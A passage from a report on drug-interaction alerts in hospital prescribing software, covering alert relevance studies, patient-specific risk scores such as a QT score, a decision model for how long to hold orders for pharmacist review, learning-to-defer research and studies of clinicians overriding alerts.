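Fung and colleagues later found that each of the three commercial databases covered at least 99.8% of the alerts the list would generate. They also suggested adding some drug pairs that all three databases call contraindicated. In *Variation in high-priority drug-drug interaction alerts across institutions and electronic health records*, McEvoy, Sittig and colleagues (2016) found that the alerts clinicians see differ considerably between hospitals, with few hard stops even for these interactions. The databases contain the warnings, so the differences probably arise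 largely from how each hospital sets up its software.

Tilson and colleagues, a later group of 20 experts, recommended a permanent national panel to update a standard list of interactions at least once a year. They wanted no more than three severity grades, with interrupting alerts only for the highest, and warned that few drug combinations are truly contraindicated. Creating a generally accepted list has proved difficult. *Countrywide prevalence of critical drug interactions in Hungarian outpatients* found no such list, so it combined several, including an American list of 25 interactions for community pharmacies.

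The result also depends on what a panel is asked. In *Clinically Relevant Interactions with Anti-Infectives on Intensive Care Units*, experienced German hospital pharmacists rated 88 drug pairs that colleagues had already intervened on. They agreed on 59% in the first round and 93% after the second. They judged 65 of the pairs clinically relevant. That is a larger share than the American panel kept, but "relevant" is an easier standard to meet than "contraindicated". A Dutch panel judged 38% of 148 possible interactions irrelevant in intensive care.

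### Correct alerts that don't matter to the patient

Bauer and colleagues measured how often an alert graded severe matters for the patient. They studied 160 patients in four departments at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany, one to three days after admission. The hospital's rule-based software had produced 1,799 alerts for these patients and classified 609 as severe. Two pharmacists independently assessed every severe alert and 38 alerts about duplicate prescriptions, and consulted a third if they couldn't agree.

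Of the 647 alerts, the pharmacists judged 535 (82.7%) to be correct in content, but only 105 of those (19.6%) to be relevant to the patient. The positive predictive value was therefore about 16%. If the hospital had turned these alerts into holds, about five of every six reviews would have been unnecessary, even though it had already customised the software to reduce excess alerts.

Four recurring patterns account for 83 of the 112 incorrect alerts, including warnings about high potassium from products that contain very little of it. A database company can fix the rules behind these patterns for every customer at once. Irrelevant alerts are harder to fix because the warning is true of the drugs and the software needs more information about the patient. A typical one warned against combining candesartan, a blood pressure drug, with spironolactone. Together they can raise potassium to dangerous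 levels, but the pharmacists judged the alert irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal.

That judgement is questionable if the patient has just started one of the drugs, since potassium may rise later. The study looked at each patient once and did not follow up. It also examined alerts that remained visible after prescribing. For some types, such as allergies, doctors had already seen a pop-up while ordering and may have corrected the real problems then. This could help explain why no allergy alert was relevant.

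The software also missed some problems. Pharmacists made 244 interventions during ward rounds, and 158 of them were unrelated to an alert. Often the patient needed a drug that nobody had prescribed. A hospital that measures its pharmacists' work only by how quickly they clear holds could discourage this kind of review.

### How the patient's record changes the grade

Companies that sell interaction data can't easily fix irrelevant alerts themselves, so the hospital has to add the patient's details. Phansalkar and colleagues explain that using age or laboratory values requires close integration with each hospital's records, which the companies don't control.

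In *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*, Chou, Boyce and colleagues (2021) graded eight interactions against the patient's condition. Clinicians at an Arizona hospital often dismissed alerts for these interactions. Four pharmacists wrote a decision tree for each one. Depending on the patient, the same pair of drugs could be rated "avoid", "usually avoid or minimize risk" or "no special precautions". When applied to three months of hospital records, the trees could have cut interrupting alerts by more than half. Because this was calculated from past data, it doesn't show whether patients would have been as safe.

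Potassium is a relatively simple case. Chou and colleagues cite a project by Muylle and others in which alerts interrupted doctors about potassium-raising combinations only if a recent potassium result was at least 5 mmol/L. Interrupting alerts fell by 92.8%, with no statistically significant change in the rate of high potassium. Such a rule needs a recent test, because a missing result can't be assumed to be normal. Poor kidney function and diabetes also increase the danger, so a patient with failing kidneys and a potassium of 4.8 may need attention before reaching the threshold.

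When a patient has poor kidney function, the prescribed dose matters as much as the test result. The Erlangen software warned about sitagliptin, a diabetes drug, in a patient whose kidneys filtered at about a third of the normal rate. The doctor had already prescribed the correct reduced dose, but the rule checked only the kidney result.

Clotting tests are harder to interpret because the warfarin interaction develops slowly. An INR of 4 is a strong reason to avoid the antibiotic, but an INR of 2.5 tonight is a poor guide to next week's. Chou and colleagues' decision tree for warfarin with antidepressants uses age, past ulcers or gut bleeding, and other drugs that increase bleeding, but not the INR. Leaving it out makes sense for antidepressants that weaken platelets, because the INR doesn't measure that effect.

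Planned monitoring can also lower the risk if someone reads the result and acts on it. The risk can also be lower if the patient has already tolerated the two drugs together. A patient who has taken both for a year with stable blood tests probably doesn't need a hold each time a doctor renews the prescription. Phansalkar and colleagues raise this problem but note that database companies can't see how a doctor responded to an earlier alert. A higher dose or a kidney injury should still prompt a new review, because the patient may no longer tolerate the combination.

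Sometimes the danger comes from stopping a drug. If a patient takes clonidine and propranolol, both used for blood pressure, stopping the clonidine can make blood pressure rise. A rule that runs only when someone orders a new drug will miss this.

### Two patients on the same drugs

A single grade can combine several patient factors, as in the case of heart rhythm. The QT interval, measured on a heart tracing, is the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and reset electrically. Doctors correct it for heart rate and call the result QTc. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, which can trigger torsades de pointes, a fast and sometimes fatal rhythm.

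*Development and Validation of a Risk Score to Predict QT Interval Prolongation in Hospitalized Patients* (Tisdale et al., 2013) describes a score built from the records of 900 patients in cardiac care units and tested on another 300. A total of 6 or less is low risk, 7 to 10 is moderate, and 11 or more is high.

For example, two patients take citalopram, an antidepressant, and each has an order for ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug. Both drugs can lengthen the QT interval. One patient is a 45-year-old man with a potassium of 4.2 mEq/L and a QTc of 410 milliseconds. The other is a 76-year-old woman with a potassium of 3.3 mEq/L and a QTc of 460 milliseconds.

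| Item | Points | Man, 45 | Woman, 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 68 or over | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Female sex | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Takes a loop diuretic (a strong water pill) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Potassium 3.5 mEq/L or lower | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| QTc on admission 450 milliseconds or more | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Acute heart attack | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sepsis | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Heart failure | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes one QT-prolonging drug | 3 | 3 | 3 |
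| Takes two or more such drugs | 3 more | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **21 at most** | **6 (low)** | **12 (high)** |

The score puts the two patients in different bands, which a rule that checks only the drug pair can't do. Clinicians can also use it to decide what to do. If a nurse gives the woman potassium and her level rises to 4, her score drops to 10, in the moderate band. Replacing ondansetron with a drug that doesn't affect the QT interval would lower it by another 3 points.

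The man's score is at the top of the low-risk band, and a loop diuretic alone would move him to moderate risk, so his low score doesn't make the combination safe. If nobody has recorded a heart tracing or measured potassium, software that gives missing results zero points will underestimate the risk. Cut-offs also differ between tools. Chou and colleagues' tree for citalopram uses many of the same factors but counts a QT interval only if it is above 480 milliseconds.

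Tisdale and colleagues then used the score in alerts, which they tested in *Effectiveness of a Clinical Decision Support System for Reducing the Risk of QT Interval Prolongation in Hospitalized Patients* (2014). When a doctor ordered a drug that can cause torsades de pointes for a patient at moderate or high risk, the pharmacist entering the order saw an alert and could suggest another drug or closer monitoring. The researchers compared 1,200 cardiac care unit patients from before the alerts were introduced with 1,200 from after. After they adjusted for other differences, the odds of a prolonged QTc were 35% lower with the alerts.

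This is encouraging for alerts that depend on the patient, but the study was not randomised, and other changes in care could explain part of the improvement. The outcome was also a finding on a heart tracing, which is much more common than the dangerous rhythm itself. Cardiac units record many tracings, so the score may work less well on a surgical ward, where a patient's last tracing might be a year old.

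### Why severity alone can't set a deadline

All three databases in the Emirates study rate digoxin with amiodarone as a major interaction, so a hospital that holds every order with a major interaction for up to an hour would hold this one. When a patient on digoxin starts amiodarone tablets, the digoxin level usually rises over days, and a laboratory can measure it. As with the warfarin order, the pharmacist could often deal with this the next morning, so an hour-long hold at night would achieve little.

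Waiting the same hour could be fatal for a patient with anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The treatment is epinephrine, which interacts with beta-blockers, a common group of heart drugs. Chou and colleagues include anaphylaxis as a patient factor in their tree for this pair. A patient who can't breathe needs epinephrine within minutes, whatever grade the database gives the interaction.

The speed of an interaction mainly determines whether someone must review the order before the first dose. How long the hold can last depends instead on how urgently the patient needs the drug, because a new drug can't interact until the patient receives it. A hospital can hold a cholesterol tablet overnight with almost no risk, but not an antibiotic for septic shock.

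Whether the harm can be reversed matters most when the deadline passes without an answer. If a blood test would reveal the harm early and a doctor could correct it, it may be reasonable to release the drug with a test already booked. A high INR can often be corrected before the patient bleeds, but the damage from a bleed in the brain may be permanent.

*Potential drug-drug interactions of antiretrovirals and antimicrobials detected by three databases* notes that Micromedex lists the onset of an interaction as well as its severity. A drug database can't show how urgently a patient needs a drug, because that depends on why the patient needs it, and hospital data may not record the reason either. Chou and colleagues had to leave out one branch of their epinephrine tree because their data format didn't directly link a drug to the condition it was treating. A hospital could instead use the order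 form to ask the prescriber how soon the patient needs the first dose.

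## How to calculate whether to hold and for how long

A hospital that knows how soon a patient needs the first dose can weigh that need against the risk of the interaction. Doctors have had a method for similar choices since the 1970s. It starts with the therapeutic threshold, which *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* describes as the probability of disease at which a doctor with no further test available is indifferent between treating and not treating. If treating a sick patient gains nine units of health and treating a well one loses one, the threshold is 10%, because 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1.

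*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added an imperfect test to the choice between treating and withholding treatment. If the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, the doctor withholds treatment, and if it is above a higher "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor treats without testing. Between the two, the doctor runs the test and follows its result.

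A pharmacist's review of a held drug order is like a laboratory test in that it is worth doing only if it could change what happens next. But laboratory results normally come back, whereas a pharmacist may not respond, and the patient goes untreated in the meantime. A rule for holds therefore has to account for the waiting time.

### What a review is worth

Four quantities determine the value of a completed review:

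- p is the chance of harm if the hospital releases the drug.
- H is the size of that harm.
- r is the chance that a review averts it.
- c is the cost of interrupting the reviewer.

The value of the review is V = p × r × H − c, where H and c can be in any unit as long as it is the same for both. The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any hospital. If p is 0.02, r is 0.5, H is 100 points and c is 0.1 points, the review prevents 1 point of expected harm, and subtracting c gives a V of 0.9 points.

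If delay had no downside, the hospital should hold any order for which V is above zero, that is, when p is above c ÷ (r × H). In this example, the threshold is 0.2%, or one harmed patient in 500 orders. It is low because the example treats the harm as a thousand times worse than an interruption.

The chance of harm, p, is much smaller than the positive predictive value, which was about 16% at Erlangen. If p were 2% for those alerts, and only relevant alerts led to harm, one relevant alert in eight would end in harm.

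The value of r also depends on what would happen without a hold. For the woman on warfarin, suppose a review before the first dose prevents the harm 50% of the time and a review the next morning prevents it 48% of the time. The hold adds only 0.02 to r and prevents 0.04 points of harm, less than the 0.1 points of harm from interrupting the night pharmacist. With meperidine, a review the next morning may prevent nothing, in which case the whole of r is due to the hold.

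Reviewers can also mistakenly stop a drug the patient needs. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* includes a similar error in its four-term formula for the expected value of a test, where one term covers healthy patients who are treated because of a false positive. If pharmacists wrongly stopped 1% of the safe orders they reviewed, and each mistake did 10 points of harm, V would fall by about 0.1, as much as it does from the interruption itself.

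The harm from interrupting a reviewer depends on what they are doing. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, worked out when a computer should notify someone about an email. They average the harm of an interruption over the tasks the person might be doing, weighted by probability. If there is a 30% chance that the pharmacist is preparing chemotherapy, where the harm is 0.5, and it is otherwise 0.05, the average, c, is about 0.19. They also allow for grouping several messages into one alert and for how often people check their messages unprompted. For example, a pharmacist who already looks at the list every ten minutes gains little from being paged about a cholesterol tablet.

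### The deadline

Suppose nobody has answered yet, and the hospital can either release the drug now or hold it for one more minute. Let a be the chance that an answer comes in that minute, given that none has come so far. The extra minute is worth a × V on average. It costs d, the harm the patient suffers from one more minute without the drug. The hospital should keep holding while

a × V > d

and release the drug when d catches up.

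In the example, let the answer rate a be 0.1 per minute, which means an average wait of ten minutes. Then a × V is 0.09. If the harm per minute of delay grows as 0.006t, where t is the time in minutes, it reaches 0.09 at t = 15, so the deadline is 15 minutes.

The table shows, for several deadlines, how much the hospital gains by holding the order instead of releasing it at once. This gain is the value of the reviews that arrive in time minus the loss from delay.

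| Deadline | Holds answered in time | Net value per hold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 39% | 0.30 |
| 10 minutes | 63% | 0.41 |
| 15 minutes | 78% | 0.43 |
| 20 minutes | 86% | 0.42 |
| 30 minutes | 95% | 0.37 |
| 60 minutes | 99.8% | 0.31 |

A deadline of 10 or 20 minutes is nearly as good as 15. With a one-hour deadline, almost every hold gets an answer, so a hospital that judged its policy by the share of holds answered would choose it, but it loses more than a quarter of the value.

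Calling a second reviewer who is equally likely to answer doubles the answer rate to 0.2 per minute and extends the deadline to 30 minutes. The deadline is longer because each further minute now has a better chance of producing an answer. Few patients would wait that long, since the average wait for an answer falls to five minutes. The net value rises to 0.75, or 0.65 after subtracting another 0.1 for the second interruption, so the call is worth making. This assumes that the two reviewers answer independently, which would not be true if, for example, both were attending the same cardiac arrest.

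For some drugs, delay does harm from the first minute. If that harm is a constant 0.2 per minute, it exceeds 0.09 from minute zero, and it also exceeds the 0.18 that applies with the second reviewer. The AI should release the drug immediately and alert the pharmacist at the same time, who can still tell the nurse to stop an infusion or watch the patient more closely.

Rearranging the rule shows that it favors a hold only when p exceeds (c + d ÷ a) ÷ (r × H), where d ÷ a is the penalty for the average wait. With one reviewer and a delay penalty of 0.2 per minute, the threshold rises from 0.2% to 4.2%.

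Uncertainty about the patient can also change the decision. Horvitz and colleagues average the harm from delay over the possible levels of urgency, as they do for interruptions. Suppose an antibiotic order doesn't state its reason. There is a 10% chance that the patient has septic shock, where delay does 1 point of harm per minute, and a 90% chance of a minor infection, where it does 0.01. The average is 0.109 points per minute, so the hospital should release the drug at once even though the infection is probably minor.

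### When the deadline rule is optimal

The rule looks only one minute ahead, so it could miss a reason to wait longer. In *Infinitesimal Look-Ahead Stopping Rules*, Ross (1969) proved when looking only a moment ahead is enough. In one example, a seller waits for offers that arrive at random while the cost of waiting mounts. If the arrival rate never rises and the cost per minute never falls, the seller should stop as soon as the expected gain from waiting a moment longer is less than its cost. A hold fits this example if we treat the reviewer's answer as a single offer worth V. Under the same conditions, once another minute of waiting is not worthwhile, no later minute will be either.

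Both conditions are plausible for many orders. Each further minute of delay tends to do more harm to patients with a serious infection, and a reviewer who has ignored a page for half an hour is less likely to answer in the next minute than one who has just received it. The falling chance of an answer produces a deadline even when the harm per minute is constant. With a constant harm of 0.05 and a constant answer rate of 0.1, the hospital would hold the order indefinitely under the rule, since 0.09 always exceeds 0.05. But if there is a 20% chance at the start that the pager is off, that chance rises the longer the reviewer doesn't answer, and the hospital should release the drug after about 12 minutes.

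The conditions fail if the answer rate is about to rise. Suppose the only pharmacist is at an emergency for exactly ten more minutes and will then answer at a rate of 0.5 per minute, while each minute of delay does 0.03 of harm. The rule would release the order immediately because there is no chance of an answer in the next minute. But waiting would do about 0.36 of harm in total and bring a benefit of 0.9. The harm per minute of delay can also fall. Once a surgeon has made the first cut, a preventive antibiotic has lost most of its benefit, and another minute of delay may matter less than the one before.

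*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a mathematics chapter on optimal stopping, shows that looking one step ahead is reliable when it favours waiting but may favour stopping too soon. With correct inputs, the deadline rule can therefore fail by releasing a drug too early but not by holding it too long. The chapter's remedy is to also compare stopping now with stopping at later times, and to wait if any of them is better. For the absent pharmacist, looking 15 minutes ahead would be enough.

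### Orders that should stay held

The deadline rule applies only if, when nobody reviews the order, the patient is better off with the drug than without it. Let B be the drug's expected benefit compared with whatever the patient could have instead. Releasing an unreviewed order is worth B − p × H, and holding it is worth zero. If p × H is larger than B, releasing the order is worse than holding it no matter how long the wait, so the order should stay held until someone reviews it.

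In the worked example, expected harm is 2 points. An antibiotic for a bloodstream infection might have a benefit of 30, so the hospital should release it at the deadline. A sleeping pill with a benefit of 1 should stay on hold. Suppose meperidine has a 10% chance of seriously harming a patient on a monoamine oxidase inhibitor. Expected harm is then 10 points, and the benefit is small if the ward has another painkiller that is safe for the patient, because B includes only the benefit meperidine would add.

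The hospital should make this comparison using the benefit remaining at the deadline. A drug that was worth giving at 10 p.m. may no longer be worth its risk at midnight, and the reverse can happen if the patient gets worse. According to the tuberculosis paper, treatment thresholds also depend on how ill the patient is and change as the patient improves or deteriorates.

An order that stays held still needs an answer, because the reviewer may find that the patient stopped the interacting drug weeks ago, or may choose a substitute. If the reviewer doesn't respond, the hospital should therefore escalate the order. The same applies where the law forbids release without a pharmacist's approval, as in China. There, the calculated deadline becomes the time by which the hospital must reach someone else.

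| Expected benefit and harm | Value of waiting | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|
| Harm exceeds benefit | Any | Hold until someone answers, and escalate |
| Benefit exceeds harm | V is zero or less | Release without a hold |
| Benefit exceeds harm | V is positive, but delay costs more than a × V from the start | Release at once, with an alert in parallel |
| Benefit exceeds harm | a × V exceeds the cost of delay at first | Hold until the deadline, then release |

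The last row is timed release, which some hospitals have tried in practice.

### How volume breaks a deadline

So far we have treated the answer rate as fixed, but it depends on how many other holds the reviewer has. If one pharmacist can complete an average of 20 reviews an hour, she is busy 60% of the time when 12 holds arrive each hour and 90% when 18 arrive. She can keep up with either load, but holds wait much longer at the higher one.

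| Holds per hour | Average time to an answer | Share over 15 minutes | Waiting that one more hold adds for other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.5 minutes | 14% | 11 minutes |
| 15 | 12 minutes | 29% | 36 minutes |
| 18 | 30 minutes | 61% | 4.5 hours |

The average wait in hours, including the review itself, is 1 ÷ (20 − holds per hour). This assumes that holds arrive at random at a steady rate, that review times vary widely around an average of three minutes (an exponential distribution), and that one reviewer takes holds in order without breaks. It also assumes that no hold leaves the queue before its review and that the queue has settled into its long-run pattern. At 18 holds an hour, settling can take most of a day, so waits will be shorter than the table shows on a night shift that starts with an empty list, though they will be longer on a shift in which ten holds arrive together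 after a ward round.

A hospital can't judge each hold separately because each one also delays other patients, as the last column shows. At 18 holds an hour, one more hold per hour adds 30 minutes of waiting for its own patient and 270 minutes in total for everyone else. A hold with a small positive V can therefore do net harm.

In this simple queue, the chance of an answer in the next minute stays constant as long as nobody knows a hold's place in line. It is 0.133 at 12 holds an hour and 0.033 at 18. Putting those rates into the earlier example, with V at 0.9 and delay costing 0.006t, gives deadlines of 20 minutes and 5 minutes. On the quieter shift, 93% of holds would get an answer in time. On the busier one only about 15% would, so the hospital would delay nearly every order by five minutes and then release most of them unread. (Releases would shorten the queue somewhat and improve on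 that figure.)

A longer deadline doesn't fix this. Cutting the number of holds from 18 an hour to 12 reduces the average wait from 30 minutes to 7.5. Keeping 18 holds an hour but adding a second, equally fast pharmacist to the same list reduces it to under 4 minutes.

### Models that learn when to defer

Computer scientists study the same choice under the name "learning to defer", a term that *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced for a model that can either make a prediction or pass the case to a person. Earlier methods gave the model a fixed penalty for every case it passed on. The paper replaced this penalty with the person's expected error on that case. In its example, a model that is poor at detecting a rare form of melanoma should pass such cases to a doctor, unless the doctor is even worse at detecting them. This is a reason to estimate r separately for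 each type of interaction and reviewer, since an on-call surgeon may know less than the software about antiretroviral drugs.

The basic framework sets no limit on the human reviewer's time. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) point out that it also assumes a fixed penalty for each deferral and an immediate answer. They add a queue of social media posts awaiting human review. Their algorithm sends a post for review only if the expected loss from skipping review exceeds the estimated congestion that reviewing it would cause, based on how many similar posts are already waiting. In simulations, the algorithm did substantially better than methods that ignored congestion. The platform keeps or removes each post immediately, and any review comes later, so leaving a post up while it awaits review is most like releasing a drug and alerting a physician at the same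 time.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that answers questions and can pass them to a queue of experts. It shows that the best policy is to defer when the model's accuracy at its current confidence level falls below a threshold, and that this threshold drops as the backlog grows. A hospital following this policy would hold only the more dangerous orders on a busy night, a considerable change from using a fixed list of severity grades. But the analysis assumes that every wrong answer is equally harmful and that the experts are always right. Deferred questions also wait until an expert gets to them, so the paper doesn't cover timed release.

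Their tests on real questions are less encouraging about confidence scores. They had small Qwen models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as the score. The score was informative on two sets of mathematics problems but nearly useless on medical exam questions. Even when all 20 answers to a medical question matched, the two models were right only 79% and 68% of the time. A policy that treated the scores as accurate probabilities incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss on the medical questions as the best learning policy. Stronger models may be better calibrated, but a hospital would need to check this on its own orders before using a model's confidence as p.

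*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) gives a similar warning about its confidence score for epilepsy prescriptions. A clinic would have to set the cut-off before use, recheck it as its patients change, and link it to a process for reviewing deferred cases.

Reviewers' accuracy can also change during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning but 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were correct and defers to the expert less when accuracy drops. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead ties accuracy to workload, so each case sent to a person slightly changes how well that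 person handles the next. If fatigue lowered r from 0.5 to 0.35 in the worked example, V would fall to 0.6 and the deadline to 10 minutes. Both papers tested their systems on simulated declines in expert accuracy. The results show that a system can adapt to an assumed pattern of fatigue, but they don't measure how quickly a night pharmacist tires.

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) believe their study, *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, is the first to test learning to defer on medical data with real human readings. They used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI help. Ordinary learning to defer reached 92.0% accuracy, the same as the AI alone and about the same as the radiologists alone (91.9%). When the system could also send a case to a radiologist together with the AI's opinion, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and people read 38% of cases. The dataset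 is small, and the researchers had to pool the radiologists into one composite reader. Still, the result suggests that how a hold presents its reasons may matter as much as which orders it stops.

Two other designs deal with problems specific to hospitals. *MPD$^2$-Router* (2026), built for glaucoma screening, chooses only among available experts, as any escalation list should. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) separates passing a case to a clinician from requesting missing information. A drug-screening system could likewise show the prescriber one question, such as whether the patient still takes warfarin, before interrupting a pharmacist. The evaluation of *Decide, Ask, or Defer* used synthetic cases and had no clinically validated standard for when to defer.

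### The numbers hospitals don't have

Applying the deadline rule to real orders requires estimates that mostly don't exist. The worked example shows which estimates matter most by changing one input in each row and leaving the others unchanged.

| Change to the example | Deadline |
|---|---|
| None | 15 minutes |
| Chance of harm 0.5% instead of 2% | 2.5 minutes |
| Chance of harm 5% | 40 minutes |
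| Review averts harm 25% of the time instead of 50% | 7 minutes |
| Interruption costs twice as much | 13 minutes |
| Delay costs half as much | 30 minutes |

Doubling the penalty assigned to an interruption barely changes the deadline if reviewers aren't overloaded. Varying the chance of harm tenfold moves it between a couple of minutes and 40, and that much uncertainty is realistic because the evidence on most interactions is rough. Even a good odds ratio must be combined with the patient's baseline risk to give a probability. Errors in p, r and H have the same proportional effect because the formula multiplies them.

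The chance that a review averts harm is perhaps the least studied input. Hospitals often record whether a prescriber accepted a pharmacist's advice, but seldom whether the patient would otherwise have been hurt. The harm from delay is better known for a few emergencies than for ordinary orders, and nobody has a curve of harm in points per minute for a missed dose of a blood pressure drug. Answer rates are the easiest to obtain because software can record the time of each hold and reply. Timing studies also give some starting values.

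Even with perfect data, someone would have to make a value judgment about how many hours of untreated pain are as bad as one serious bleed. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) criticises the original threshold model for not explicitly including the decision-maker's values and preferences. According to the tuberculosis paper, there is still no agreed way to determine a therapeutic threshold, despite several attempts. A hospital committee would probably do better to sort orders into a few classes of urgency and harm, with a default action for each, than to calculate an exact deadline for every order.

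Hospitals can improve some of these estimates by having pharmacists check a random sample of the orders their software let through, much as the Chinese standard requires spot checks of prescriptions reviewed by software. The sample would let a hospital estimate the harm its holds miss. A hospital that reviews only held orders learns little about that harm. Saketos and colleagues describe the same problem in a system that learns from experts only about the cases it defers. If the system becomes overconfident about one type of case, it stops deferring that type and never receives the corrections that would reveal the mistake.

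## What alert records and incident reports show about ignored warnings

Hospitals have decades of records on how clinicians respond to alerts, which give some idea of how clinicians might respond to holds. When a doctor dismisses an alert, the software normally logs the time, the drug and the reason the doctor picked from a menu.

### How often doctors override

In most log studies, doctors override about nine in ten drug interaction alerts. Weingart and colleagues (2003), in *Physicians' Decisions to Override Computerized Drug Alerts in Primary Care*, found that American primary care doctors overrode 89.4% of high-severity interaction alerts. Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014) reported an override rate of 95.1% in *Drug Interaction Alert Override Rates in the Meaningful Use Era*.

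Recent reviews agree that override rates are high but differ on how much they vary. Alruwaili and colleagues reported rates consistently above 90% for interaction alerts. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a rapid review for the US government, found that rates for medication alerts in general varied between studies. The second description seems safer, since at least one hospital that sorted its interaction alerts by severity had a rate of about 71%.

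Allergy alerts can have even higher override rates. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, analysed every allergy alert that prescribers saw in 2023 at a 1,306-bed hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 alerts.

Alert logs record the same override whether a doctor reads the warning and manages the risk or clicks without reading, so an override alone does not show that the doctor ignored the alert.

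The reasons physicians select from the menu don't reliably separate the two. In Alabama, the most common reason given for allergy alerts was "Interaction noted, will take precautions" (42.8%), which refers to an interaction rather than an allergy. Physicians told the researchers informally that they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

Repeated alerts also make the override rate harder to interpret. The Alabama alerts came from 9,111 patients, an average of 11.1 alerts per patient. If a doctor decides that a patient tolerates a drug and then reorders it ten times, the log may contain ten overrides that all reflect one decision.

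### How many overrides are mistakes

Reviewers have to read charts to find out which overrides were mistakes, and this takes so long that they usually work from a sample. *Wide variation and patterns of physicians’ responses to drug–drug interaction alerts* sampled 2% of the overrides.

In *Evaluation of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alert Overrides in the Intensive Care Unit* (2017), Wong and colleagues collected 47,449 alert overrides from 2009 to 2011 in intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital and assessed a random sample against criteria they had set in advance. They considered 94% of allergy overrides appropriate, compared with 84% for drug interactions, 57% for drugs that are risky for older patients, and 27% for kidney function.

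If a pharmacist at this hospital had reviewed every order after a doctor overrode an alert, the reviews would have found a mistake in about 6 of every 100 allergy overrides, 16 of every 100 interaction overrides and 73 of every 100 kidney overrides. *Making Healthcare Safer IV* also concludes that whether an override is appropriate depends largely on the type of alert. A hospital that wants few but useful holds might therefore do better to start with kidney dosing than with allergies.

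*Prospective Evaluation of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Over-rides in the Intensive Care Unit* (2018), by the same group, followed patients forward in time. Two reviewers independently assessed 2,448 overrides from six intensive care units and considered 81.6% appropriate. Counting both definite and potential adverse drug events (injuries from a drug), they found 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

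Adjusted for other factors, the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override. Masud and colleagues cite a sixfold increase in risk as a reason to take such overrides seriously. But reviewers call an override inappropriate because they think the drug endangers the patient, so these patients would probably suffer more harm even if the doctor had read the full alert. The study doesn't show how many of the injuries a different response would have prevented.

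Roughly four in ten of the harmful events followed overrides that the reviewers judged appropriate. Appropriate overrides had a lower rate of harm but were far more common, so the rates imply about 55 events after appropriate overrides and 74 after inappropriate ones. Some patients in intensive care need a risky drug, and holding those orders would mainly have delayed treatment. Closer monitoring might have helped these patients more.

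### Fatigue, irrelevance and habit

High override rates could result from irrelevant alerts even without alert fatigue, the usual explanation. If only 16% of severe alerts are relevant, as at Erlangen, a perfectly attentive doctor would override most of them. The two explanations predict different things beyond high override rates.

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Overload | Doctors accept a smaller share of alerts when they receive more of them, even if the alerts are equally relevant |
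| Desensitisation | Doctors often accept a new alert at first, then less and less over the following weeks |
| Irrelevant alerts, correctly overridden | Doctors accept alerts about real dangers and override the rest, and chart reviewers mostly agree |
| Habit | A doctor's past dismissals predict the next one, whatever the alert is about |

Ancker and colleagues (2017) tested the first two explanations in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*. They used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians, covering drug alerts and reminders about recommended care. About a quarter of a clinician's drug alerts and a third of the reminders were repeats for the same patient within a year.

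The clearest results were for reminders. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received in a visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw had no detectable effect. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, as it would be expected to if clinicians were becoming desensitised.

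These findings support alert overload more than general work overload as an explanation for ignored warnings, but they don't fully separate fatigue from good judgement. A visit that triggers many reminders usually involves a sicker patient, whose doctor may have more urgent things to do. A repeated alert is also less informative than the first, since the doctor may already have considered the problem and decided to continue. The study also took place in outpatient clinics, where working conditions differ from those of a night shift on a hospital ward.

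In 70% of the allergy alerts in the Alabama records, the hospital had already given the patient the drug that triggered the alert, often after someone had recorded the allergy. If the patient had no reaction, the alert was probably a false alarm. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could suppress 52 to 70% of its allergy alerts on this basis.

However, if doctors were overriding alerts because they had checked the patient's history, they should have accepted noticeably more of the alerts about drugs with no such history. They accepted 1.2% of those alerts and 1.0% of the others. The severity of the recorded reaction also made little difference, as prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of alerts about milder ones.

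This pattern looks more like habit than case-by-case judgement, a possibility Masud and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't prove habit, because only 9.7% of alerts involved the exact drug in the allergy record. Most of the rest concerned a related drug, and many of those alerts may have been irrelevant whether or not the patient had taken the drug before. Patients may also have tolerated a drug at another hospital. But even for exact matches, the override rate was 98.7%.

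Wang, Goh and colleagues used electronic records from a Singapore hospital to study whether doctors dismiss alerts out of habit. Doctors who had dismissed an alert were more likely to dismiss it again, often within seconds. This supports habit as an explanation, but a doctor who correctly decides that an alert is useless will also dismiss it quickly every time.

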